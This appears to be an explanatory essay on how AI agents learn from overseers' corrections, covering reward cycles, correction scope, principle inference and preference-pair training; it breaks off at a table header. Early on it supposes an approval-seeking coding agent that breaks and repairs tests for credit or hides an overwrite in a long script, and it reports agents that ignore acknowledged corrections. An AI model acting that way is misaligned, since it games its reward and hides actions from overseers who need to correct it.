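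Ho and colleagues give the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path to the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step toward the house. If Fido understands the biscuits as a sign that he is doing the right thing, he will walk to the house. If he only wants biscuits, he will do better by walking back and forth on the path forever, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit. They call this a *positive reward cycle*. A teacher who expected Fido to maximize biscuits would avoid creating such a cycle, for example by rewarding him only when he reached the door.

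In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves by virtual dogs in a small garden, using a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They later said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would find worthwhile. By their own judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of moves that gives the dog a net reward each time it completes the loop. On average, a dog could walk a loop through the forbidden flowerbeds and gain 1.2, where the treats were worth 1.

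Praise and scolding are obviously messages, so a scale that includes them might have encouraged people to communicate. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two other scales. With only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, 36 of 40 people created a cycle, and with only words, 35 of 40 did. The same tendency remained in later experiments, where the dogs improved over time or responded to the feedback. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, likewise found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but imposes no loss on the recipient to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

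A coding agent that only maximized approval could fall into the same kind of loop. If the overseer approves each repaired test, the agent would gain more by breaking and repairing tests than by finishing the job. An agent that treats a rejection as a penalty also has a reason to avoid rejections, which it could do by making backups or by burying the overwrite in a long script that the overseer won't read closely. If the agent instead treats the rejection as information about what the overseer wants, it gains nothing by hiding the overwrite, because the overseer still wouldn't want it.

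The agent still has to work out what the message means, because people use the same signals differently. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 teachers rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. For them, a reward seemed to mean that the dog was somewhere it was allowed to be. An overseer's approval can likewise mean "this is what I wanted" or only "this does no harm".

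Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that account for such differences by interpreting feedback according to the trainer's teaching strategy, including whether the trainer uses a lack of feedback as a signal. In the earlier example, the agent would keep a separate set of likelihoods for each kind of overseer and learn which kind it is working with.

The agent would also need to consider what the overseer is comparing the action with. Hilpert and colleagues found that people judged the robots partly by what the task required and partly by how the robots had done before. If an overseer rejects two versions of the settings change and answers the third with "better", they may still not want the agent to run it.

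## How far a correction should reach

Even when an overseer states the reason for a rejection, the agent has to decide where the correction applies. An overseer who says "you didn't keep a backup" may want one for this command only, for the rest of the task, for everything in this project, or in every project they supervise. They may also be speaking for the whole company. A correction's *scope* is the range of situations it applies to. It can have exceptions, since the same overseer might not care about backups of log files or reports that a script can regenerate.

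The verdicts from one session rarely show how far a correction should reach. In the settings example, five verdicts narrowed the 16 candidate reasons to "shared folder and no backup". But if all five came from one person working on one task in one project, they fit a rule for that afternoon and a permanent rule equally well. The agent has to learn the scope from the overseer's words, background knowledge, or corrections in other contexts.

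### Explanations and exceptions

An agent can set the scope of a correction by working out why the overseer objected and applying that reason wherever it holds. Explaining helps people find general rules. In an experiment in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010), 150 people studied eight robots from two invented categories. Body shape matched the category for 75% of the robots, while a subtler feature, whether the feet were pointy or flat, matched it for all of them. People who explained why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to find the foot rule than people who described the robots, but the describers learned more about individual robots.

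*The Hazards of Explanation*, by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, found that exceptions make explaining riskier. In the study, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own color, a feature that suited a cold or a warm climate, and three irrelevant features. For half the participants, climate always predicted the category. For the other half, it gave the wrong answer for two vehicles, a different two on each pass through the list, but they could still sort every vehicle correctly by remembering the colors.

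After each guess, participants saw the correct category. Some then explained aloud why the vehicle might belong there, and the others said whatever they were thinking. They went through the list until they got all ten right, up to 15 times. When the climate pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. When the pattern had no exceptions, the explainers were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In both cases, the explainers learned more about the climate features and less about the colors.

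In a second experiment, 164 people judged which of ten individuals often gave to charity. When age and personality predicted giving, but with some exceptions, people who explained as they went made more errors than people who expected to explain later. The difference was clear for the exceptions but not significant for the individuals who fit the patterns. It appeared by the second of five rounds and was still there in the fifth.

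An agent might make the same mistake with an overseer who wants backups of shared files but has twice said not to bother with generated reports. If the agent has concluded that the overseer wants to protect colleagues' work, it may keep backing up the reports. But the exceptions in these experiments were arbitrary, while an overseer's exceptions usually have a reason that the agent could discover. Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions can help when the data are noisy, as they would be if an overseer sometimes clicked the wrong button.

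*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) adapted the vehicle task for language models, replacing the unique colors with license plates. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4, and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the number that fit the general pattern, even though its context contained all the right answers. When the researchers told the models to match license plates, reasoning no longer hurt. Current models are far more capable, so the size of the effect is mostly of historical interest. But the failure came from looking for the wrong kind of rule, which more reasoning alone didn't fix.

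### Comments that spread too far

In *RLVF*, an early study of scope in language models, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 comments that each applied only in some situations and tested them on a small model, Mistral 7B. Their standard example is "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which should not affect a birthday message to a friend. When they put a comment in the prompt and told the model to use it only where relevant, the model usually followed it where it applied but also changed its answers to unrelated requests.

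Their method, C3PO, turns each comment into training data that includes cases where it should not apply. One of the comments asks for nothing but code in answer to specific Python questions. C3PO handles it as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of requests where the comment could matter and writes requests that it covers, such as "How can I implement backprop in Python?"
2. GPT-4 writes *near-scope* requests, which look related but which the comment doesn't cover, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
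3. C3PO adds unrelated requests from an existing dataset, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers all the requests. It then rewrites its answers to the covered ones so that they follow the comment.

The model then trains on a sum of three losses:

loss = L(covered requests) + λ₁ × L(unrelated requests) + λ₂ × L(near-scope requests)

The first term makes the rewritten answers more likely relative to the originals. The other two keep the model close to its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. The near-scope requests show the model where a rule stops applying, just as Winston's near misses showed the limits of what counts as an arch.

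| Method | Follows the comment where it applies (higher is better) | Changes behavior where it doesn't (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training on covered requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces overgeneralization by 30%. In the averaged scores, unwanted change falls from 0.50 to 0.15, a drop of 35 points or 70%, so the 30% presumably refers to points. The model trained only on requests the comment covers did worst on both measures, so those examples weren't enough to teach it when to ignore the comment.

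C3PO depends on GPT-4 to interpret the comment correctly. That was fairly easy here because comments like these specify which situations they cover. But an overseer who sees one bad email to their boss and says only "no emojis" hasn't specified whether the rule applies to other emails. GPT-4 would have to guess, and C3PO would train the model on that guess.

### Knowing when a preference applies

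Recent models still apply preferences too widely. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the stored preferences of imaginary users, such as a joking tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages to people such as loan officers and tax agents. All ten could recall every preference when asked, but they used unsuitable ones between 38% and 86% of the time. A prompt telling models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the rate from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2, and only slightly reduced their use of suitable ones.

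A harder test keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. In one version the user has enough credit for that coffee, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply from a list both times, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

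Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of such pairs, and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. Some of the failures are debatable, since a person that particular about coffee might prefer to wait. The models did much better when choosing from the lists than when writing their own answers, so they could often identify, at least roughly, where the preference applied.

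Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, looked for the point where this knowledge gets lost. When Gemma 4 31B was asked only which preferences suited the formal messages from *BenchPreS*, it correctly marked 99% of the unsuitable ones. But when it wrote the messages, a judge model gave them 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they reflected those same unsuitable preferences. Just telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards shifted its judgments toward applying preferences. It could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, but it too readily chose to apply them. Subtracting a fixed amount from its score for "apply" reduced the problem while largely preserving its use of suitable preferences.

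This is a good reason for an agent that has stored many corrections to decide which ones apply in a separate step, before it starts the task.

### From a correction to a checked rule

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, handles scope in separate steps of this kind. It doesn't change the agent's model. After each user message, a background process does the following:

1. *Detect a correction.* A language model reads the message and decides whether it might contain something worth keeping. In doubtful cases it passes the message on.
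2. *Interpret it.* The system reads the recent conversation and notes what the user rejected, what is still acceptable, and what wider expectation the message may imply. It has to support each point with the user's exact words.
3. *Decide whether it lasts and where it applies.* "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule the first time the user says it. The system also records conditions and exceptions.
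4. *Reconcile it with earlier rules.* The system can keep, revise or replace an existing rule, or add a new one. If the user likes short answers, "be detailed this time" leaves that rule alone, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. The system removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back.
5. *Compile a check.* The system writes down when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. It also writes three to nine test cases, at least one of which falls outside the rule. A second model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The check goes live only if the labels agree and the check itself gets every case right.

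In later tasks, TellOnce shows the agent the stored rules that seem relevant. It can check the agent's work before an action, after a file changes and before the final reply. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

In one example, a user wants comments that explain workarounds preserved in a particular project. The agent later edits a file there, keeping a workaround that retries a failed connection but deleting the comment that explains it. The edit fails the check, and the agent can get a request to restore the explanation. A reworded comment with the same meaning would pass, and the rule doesn't apply in other projects. If the system has no record of the old comment, the result is "unknown", which neither counts as compliance nor forces a revision.

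Zhou and colleagues tested steps 1 to 3 on 192 instructions: 24 recurring requests, each phrased in eight ways. The system rejected all 48 that applied only to the current task and accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. It got the whole decision right, including scope and conditions, in 175 cases. This shows that a model can identify the scope when the wording indicates it, but not how well it would guess the scope of a correction like "you didn't keep a backup", which doesn't state one.

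### Remembering a correction and obeying it

An agent can store a correction with the right scope and still ignore it, as the models often did in the earlier test of 29 preferences. To build that test, Zhou and colleagues found 142 cases in one user's coding transcripts where the agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 into new tasks that didn't mention the preferences and used the other 123 to build the memories and rules. The table shows the full comparison of five conditions, averaged across the models.

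| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks | 70.1% |

Irrelevant rules don't seem to have been the main problem, because removing them made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, or repeated it in their plan, and then didn't carry it out. Other agents treated the correction as less important than finishing the task. The last condition adds both clearer rules and a check on the work, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped more.

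The main experiments separate them better. TellOnce learned from simulated users on one set of tasks and was then tested on new tasks without further corrections. The ClawArena benchmark used tasks in workspaces whose files change over time, and the MemoryArena benchmark used travel planning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one applicable preference. PGMem was the best of the other memory systems compared. The "rules as text" column uses the rules TellOnce learned and selected, without its checks.

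| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | Rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
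| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

In travel planning, nearly all of the improvement came from the written rules. On ClawArena, the checks lowered the rate of broken preferences by another 15 or 16 percentage points for each model, but Haiku still broke a preference on more than two-thirds of the questions. Task scores stayed about the same. In a separate coding test where the feedback was about getting the task right, TellOnce raised the quality of the agent's first attempt by less than two points.

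These results are much weaker evidence about whether the agent applied rules too broadly. The main measure counts violations of preferences that apply, so an agent isn't penalized for following a rule in the wrong place unless it also gets the task wrong. For example, an agent that backed up every file on the computer would never violate "keep backups". The test of rule selection is more informative. With 47 rules stored, about 15% of the rules TellOnce selected didn't apply to the task, and it missed 7% of those that did. With 497 rules, the figures rose to 30% and 20%. Each rule comes with its conditions, so the agent can still disregard one that doesn't fit, but it has more chances to misjudge this as corrections accumulate.

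### What simulated users leave out

The users in the main experiments were language models given written profiles of what they wanted, under which conditions and with which exceptions. Zhou and colleagues compared this kind of simulated user with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real sessions. The simulator objected at 95% of the moments when the researchers had corrected the agent and stayed silent at 94% of those when they hadn't. But its corrections expressed the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67% of the time.

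The experiments also made a correction's scope easier to judge than it would be in practice. When a simulated user mixed remarks about the current task with lasting preferences, only the sentences about lasting preferences went into long-term memory. An agent working with a real overseer has to do that sorting itself. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, ran the checks that needed a model, and scored the violations. If it misread a preference the same way each time, it could score a mistake as a success.

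Real overseers also change their minds over months. TellOnce can revise its rules, and it chose the right kind of update in 15 of 16 cases from real correction logs. In 13 of the 16, it also picked the right rule to update. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and Zhou and colleagues haven't tested TellOnce with people whose preferences keep changing.

### When the scope is unclear

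TellOnce leaves unclear rules inactive, so the agent doesn't see them and nothing checks them. A clear rule that is hard to check stays visible as guidance. In the test with 192 instructions, 24 described a lasting request without making clear what should trigger it, and the system held back all 24. The result depends on the model, since Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 with the same procedure.

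An inactive rule can't restrict the wrong work, but the overseer may have to repeat the correction, which is annoying but easy for them to notice. Applying the rule to everything the same person does would save some repetition, but people often want different things in different settings. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, built four simulated users from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave. Of the 56 preferences, 18 differed between work and personal life. Memory that kept notes in files helped assistants choose the right behavior, but the assistants also applied preferences from one setting in the other. Television characters are weak evidence of how often real people's preferences differ in this way, but someone could easily let an assistant send routine work emails and want to approve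 every message to their family.

When the scope of a correction is unclear, a reasonable compromise is to apply it in the current project and widen it if the overseer makes the same correction elsewhere. The second correction is good evidence that the rule applies broadly, because the two settings have little in common apart from the fault. If the rule would come up often, the agent could ask whether the overseer means this project or all of them. People may say "always" without thinking of the exceptions, so it would help to also ask about a borderline case, for example, "Does that include reports I can regenerate?"

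## Writing the inferred principle down and testing it

Overseers often edit a draft or pick one of two outputs without saying why. A language model can write down a principle that would explain the edit or choice. The overseer can then read the principle and correct any mistakes in it, which is much harder when the preference exists only in a model's weights. But language models can give a convincing explanation for almost any choice, so the agent has to check whether the principle is right.

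### Preferences inferred from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied writing assistants whose users edit each draft before using it. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits and that a short description could capture it. The assistant's goal is to reduce the total amount of editing. Their method, CIPHER, handles each new document as follows:

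1. It finds the most similar earlier documents and the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It merges those preferences into one description and writes a draft to match.
3. If the user edits the draft substantially, it asks a language model what preference would explain the edits. Otherwise it keeps the description from step 2.
4. It stores the description for use with similar documents.

GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 documents in each of two tasks. Its preferences depended on the document's source (for example, bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for movie reviews). The assistant didn't know the source. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods that inferred one preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning.

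The written descriptions were less impressive. Gao and colleagues checked whether each one was closer to the true preference for its source than to the preferences for the other sources. Depending on the version of CIPHER, 48% to 57% of the descriptions for summaries and 36% to 49% of those for emails passed, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. The version that needed the least editing on emails scored 36% there, so a description can save the user work without accurately stating what they want.

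For example, the simulated user wanted summaries of paper abstracts to read like tweets with emojis. CIPHER's description of this preference listed emojis but also bullet points, and still listed both in round 193. The bullet points may have remained because the user didn't edit drafts that were good enough.

### From choices to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked with choices between two responses. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges outputs against a written list of principles called a constitution. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) goes the other way. It starts from people's choices and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them:

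1. *Generate.* A model sees the chosen and rejected responses and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. *Cluster.* The method groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. *Subsample.* It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. *Test.* Each principle "votes" on the other pairs. A model decides which response the principle favors, or that the principle isn't relevant.
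5. *Filter.* The method drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few.

A model then uses the list to predict choices on new pairs. Like candidate elimination, the method checks candidates against the evidence, but a language model generates the candidates, and the method can keep a candidate despite some wrong votes.

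A model can predict people's choices well even when the principles don't help, because language models already share many of people's tastes. On the AlpacaEval dataset, models predicted people's choices about as well without the principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, so that the response people had rejected was marked as the preferred one. GPT-4o then matched only 27% of the reversed choices in the test set on its own, but 66% when it was given principles inferred from 65 other reversed choices, so the principles must have contained information about the labels. Performance fell on every dataset the researchers tried when they skipped the testing and filtering steps, which shows that proposing plausible principles was not enough.

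### When principles disagree

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of principles doesn't determine what to do when two of them conflict. They measure a principle's quality by its *coverage*, the share of response pairs to which it applies, and its *accuracy*, the share of those pairs on which it favors the response the person chose.

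Suppose an overseer has made 20 choices between pairs of proposed commands, and the agent has inferred three principles from them. The agent now has two ways to clean up a shared settings file. Command A overwrites the file immediately. Command B is longer because it makes a backup first, and it prompts the overseer for where to put the copy.

| Principle | Applies to | Correct | Coverage | Accuracy | Vote |
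|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the command that keeps a backup | 4 of 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% | B |
| Choose the shorter command | 18 of 20 | 12 | 90% | 67% | A |
| Choose the command that asks fewer questions | 10 of 20 | 6 | 50% | 60% | A |

The agent picks A if it takes a majority vote of its principles. If it uses a *priority vote* with the same principles, it follows the most accurate one that applies and picks B, the option that protects the file.

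The ranking in step 5 has a similar problem. The scores are 4 for the backup principle, 6 for shortness and 2 for fewer questions, so a list with room for one principle would contain only "choose the shorter command". If backups had mattered in only one of the 20 choices, ICAI would have dropped that principle for having less than 10% coverage. The cutoff sensibly removes principles that are too specific, but an overseer's most serious objections may well concern things that rarely happen.

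Getting four out of four pairs right is weak evidence that a principle is useful. If 100 useless principles each applied to four pairs, about six would get all four right by luck. Such luck can make principles look more accurate than they are. In one run by Clifford and colleagues, the median principle on the final list applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs. The principles on that list averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs and 59% on new ones.

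Clifford and colleagues also tested ICAI+, a refined version that tries each candidate principle on a small sample and drops the weak ones early. For borderline candidates, it shows a model some pairs where the principle worked and some where it failed, and asks for a better wording. The new wording often includes an exception, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity".

The researchers ran both versions on three datasets with six models. The table gives the average scores on held-out choices. Guessing would score about 50% in every row.

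| | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted by a language model that reads the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Choices predicted by majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Choices predicted by priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Agreement between the language model and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between different models on which response a principle favors | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The language model's one-point gain is well within the margin of error. Majority vote improved more and nearly caught up, likely because a language model can use its own judgment where a principle is vague and a vote count can't, so clearer principles help the vote count more. If so, some of the language model's accuracy comes from its own preferences and shouldn't be credited to the list.

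The last row covers only cases where both models judged that the principle applied. Two runs of the same model agreed 80.5% of the time, so randomness explains much, but not all, of the disagreement between models. An agent that stores a principle and later switches to a new model may therefore behave differently even though the principle's text hasn't changed.

The agent could learn from past choices how to combine the principles, but the type of rule it uses will influence the result. Clifford and colleagues trained decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the votes. They prove that, for an odd number of principles *d*, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote, while 2*d* + 1 are enough for a priority vote. With 29 principles, a majority vote needs at least 16,384 endpoints, while 59 are enough for a priority vote. Small trees will therefore tend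 to learn priorities even if the overseer was weighing many minor considerations.

### Predicting a choice without knowing the reason

Very different principles can predict the same choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues compared two lists of principles that two models had produced from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot responses. One list included showing understanding of the user's concern and paying attention to relationships, while the other included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice about cash flow. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either one as an account of what people cared about.

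Some principles predict people's choices even though hardly anyone would endorse them. When Findeis and colleagues looked for biases, they found that "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of the choices it applied to in two large datasets. People presumably weren't trying to reward padding. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, or just looked more thorough. Findeis and colleagues say their method can't establish which principles people actually used.

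There may also be no settled principle behind a rejection. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who label data often have no real opinion or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In an analysis of two datasets, excluding the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Overseers probably have firmer views about their own files than paid labelers have about unfamiliar text. But they may have no view on whether the agent should sort the settings alphabetically, for example, and a language model asked to explain their choice will still give a reason.

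### Asking people for their reasons

Asking people why they made a choice can narrow down the explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, names the two words it doesn't understand and asks for more context. A labeler preferred the second, writing that the first was a little snarky and that asking for English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the labeler preferred the second response because it was more detailed.

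Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from such justifications. A language model rewrites each one as a general principle. The method then groups similar principles, summarizes the most typical ones in each group, and scores the summaries by how well they predict people's choices. These summaries make up half of the final list, and the other half comes from a survey in which people described how they thought AI should behave in general.

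The researchers showed 51 people a ten-principle list made this way and one made by ICAI. For personal use, 41 preferred the new list. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new list higher, two rated the ICAI list higher and six rated them equal, so the new list's win rate was 96% excluding ties.

The justifications don't account for all of this preference. In the 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, people always preferred the new list, and those themes were much more common in the general survey than in the justifications. Fairness, for example, came up in 11.5% of the survey statements but only 0.7% of the justifications. When another 50 people rated principles from the two lists one at a time, they rated the new ones no higher. The survey also measured which principles people liked, and people can like a principle that had nothing to do with the labelers' choices.

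Justifications are not fully reliable either. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been switched and defend the option they rejected. Fifty people chose between AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the chosen response for the other one. Some participants who missed the swap still gave justifications that matched their original choice, so a person's explanation can contain some memory of the real reason even when they don't notice the change.

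An overseer's comment is still better evidence than a guess based on the choice alone. In the flurk example, the labeler mentioned a reason that a model could easily have missed.

### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change the feature that supposedly mattered and see whether the judgment changes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, did this with reward models, which are models trained to score outputs as human judges would. Given two responses, their system proposes features that might explain why one scored higher. It tests each feature in both directions:

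- It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score.
- It removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower the score.

A language model makes the edits and tries to change nothing else. The reward model then scores the edited responses, and an explanation passes only if both scores move as predicted.

This is stronger evidence than a good prediction because features tend to occur together. If the polite responses in a dataset are also the longer ones, "prefers politeness" and "prefers length" will predict the same choices, however many pairs the agent looks at. Making a response more polite without making it longer can distinguish the two explanations. The system in effect creates its own near misses, whereas Winston's program needed a teacher to choose them.

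He and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of evidence. For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations pointed to the higher-scoring response 75% of the time, but only 36% passed the test in both directions. The researchers then trained smaller models to propose explanations, using those that had passed as good examples and those that had failed as bad ones. The best of these models' explanations pointed to the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, but still only 48% passed the test in both directions.

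An inferred principle can pass this test and still be wrong. In one example, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed feature was answering directly before giving background. The lower-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle having wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also made the response more accurate, so the reward model may have been responding to accuracy rather than directness. The edit to the higher-scoring response isolated directness better, because it kept the correct answer but moved it after the explanation. That response's score fell from 7.06 to 5.75.

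After both edits, the better response still scored higher, by 5.75 to 3.03. Putting the answer first may have contributed to the difference, but it can't explain all of it. A failed test can also mislead, because the edit may have been clumsy. He and colleagues had two language models rate a sample of edits, and the average scores were above 9 out of 10 for changing the intended feature and little else.

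The test explains the reward model's scores, which can match people's judgments for the wrong reasons. The features that He and colleagues flagged as suspicious in one reward model included precise-sounding uncertainty, such as adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an otherwise unchanged answer. If the score goes up, the reward model rewards the added number, but people may not care about it.

An agent can run the same kind of test on an overseer, but only a few times. It can propose the rejected command again with a backup, then ask whether a command the overseer approved with a backup would have been fine without one. Unlike a reward model, the overseer will remember the earlier version, may guess what the agent is testing, and will soon tire of the questions. The agent should save these tests for principles that would affect a lot of its work or that protect something it couldn't restore.

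## What a model learns from rejected outputs when no reason is given

Developers can also train a model on rejections without first writing down a principle. Each training example is usually a prompt with a preference pair, such as an overseer's replacement (the chosen output) and the agent's proposal (the rejected output). The pair records which output was better but not why, so the model can learn from anything that differs between the two.

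### Two ways to train on a pair

One way is to train a reward model to score the chosen output higher. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for predicting the winner of a contest. Let R(x, c) be the score of the chosen output *c* for the prompt *x*, and R(x, r) the score of the rejected output *r*. The predicted probability that a person chooses *c* is

p = σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r))

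Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number *z* into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

loss = −log p

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when *c* leads by two points.

Adding ten points to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so the reward model learns that *c* is better than *r*, but not whether either is acceptable. The overseer's rejection contained that information, but the developer loses it by turning the rejection into a pair.

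The other common way, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model itself and needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β × log[π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β × log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)])

In this formula, π(c | x) is the probability that the model being trained writes *c* in response to *x*, and π₀(c | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training. The terms with *r* are the same probabilities for the rejected output. Developers choose the positive number β, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with β × log(π / π₀) as the score.

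### How a pair assigns credit

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, like the one the robot arms used:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Let dᵢ be the value of feature *i* in the chosen output minus its value in the rejected one. The update then follows in three steps:

1. The difference between the two scores is z = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, so the loss is −log σ(z).
2. If *z* rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate −(1 − σ(z)), which is −(1 − p).
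3. If wᵢ rises slightly, *z* changes at the rate dᵢ. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate −(1 − p) × dᵢ.

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step size η:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × (1 − p) × dᵢ

Each feature gets credit in proportion to how much it differs between the two outputs, whether or not the overseer cared about it, so features that are the same in both get none. The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the overseer's choice, makes the update large when the model predicted the wrong choice and small when it was already confident of the right one.

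Suppose the overseer rejects a command that overwrites the shared settings file, only because there is no backup. In one case, they replace it with a version that makes a backup, asks colleagues first and has explanatory comments. In the other, they only add the backup. In both cases, η is 1 and all the weights start at 0, so p = 0.5.

| | Rewrite: difference | Rewrite: new weight | Backup edit: difference | Backup edit: new weight |
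|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a backup | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asks first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Has comments | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

After this step, the model trained on the rewrite fits its example better, giving the overseer's choice a probability of 0.82 compared with 0.62 for the model trained on the edit, but it has learned less about the reason. Each model then scores two new commands. The first makes a backup but doesn't ask and has no comments, and the second asks and has comments but makes no backup. The model trained on the rewrite scores them 0.5 and 1.0, so it ranks the command that could destroy the file higher. The model trained on the edit scores them 0.5 and 0, so it ranks the command that makes a backup higher.

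Training on the rewrite and then on the edit doesn't immediately fix this. The weight on backups rises to 0.88, but the other two features stay at 0.5 each, so the command without a backup still scores higher. Only after a second pass through both pairs does the weight on backups exceed the other two combined, by 1.28 to 1.27. Candidate elimination would have ruled out any objection to not asking or to missing comments after using the edit once. Gradient training lowers the weight on comments only when a rejected output has more of them than the chosen one, or when the developer adds something like a penalty on large weights.

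Real reward models are neural networks that learn their own features. Many still compute the final score as a weighted sum of these features, so the same update applies to the weights in that sum. The earlier layers also change, in ways that are harder to interpret. They may combine "backup" and "asks first" into a single feature if the two usually occur together.

With enough pairs, accidental differences can cancel out. If half the chosen commands have more comments than the rejected ones and half have fewer, the credit for comments averages to roughly zero. This works only if the number of comments is unrelated to the overseer's choice.

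### Learning a direction without a stopping point

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used pairs that differed in the number of bold section headings. Before training, their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged 5.9 of these headings per response.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
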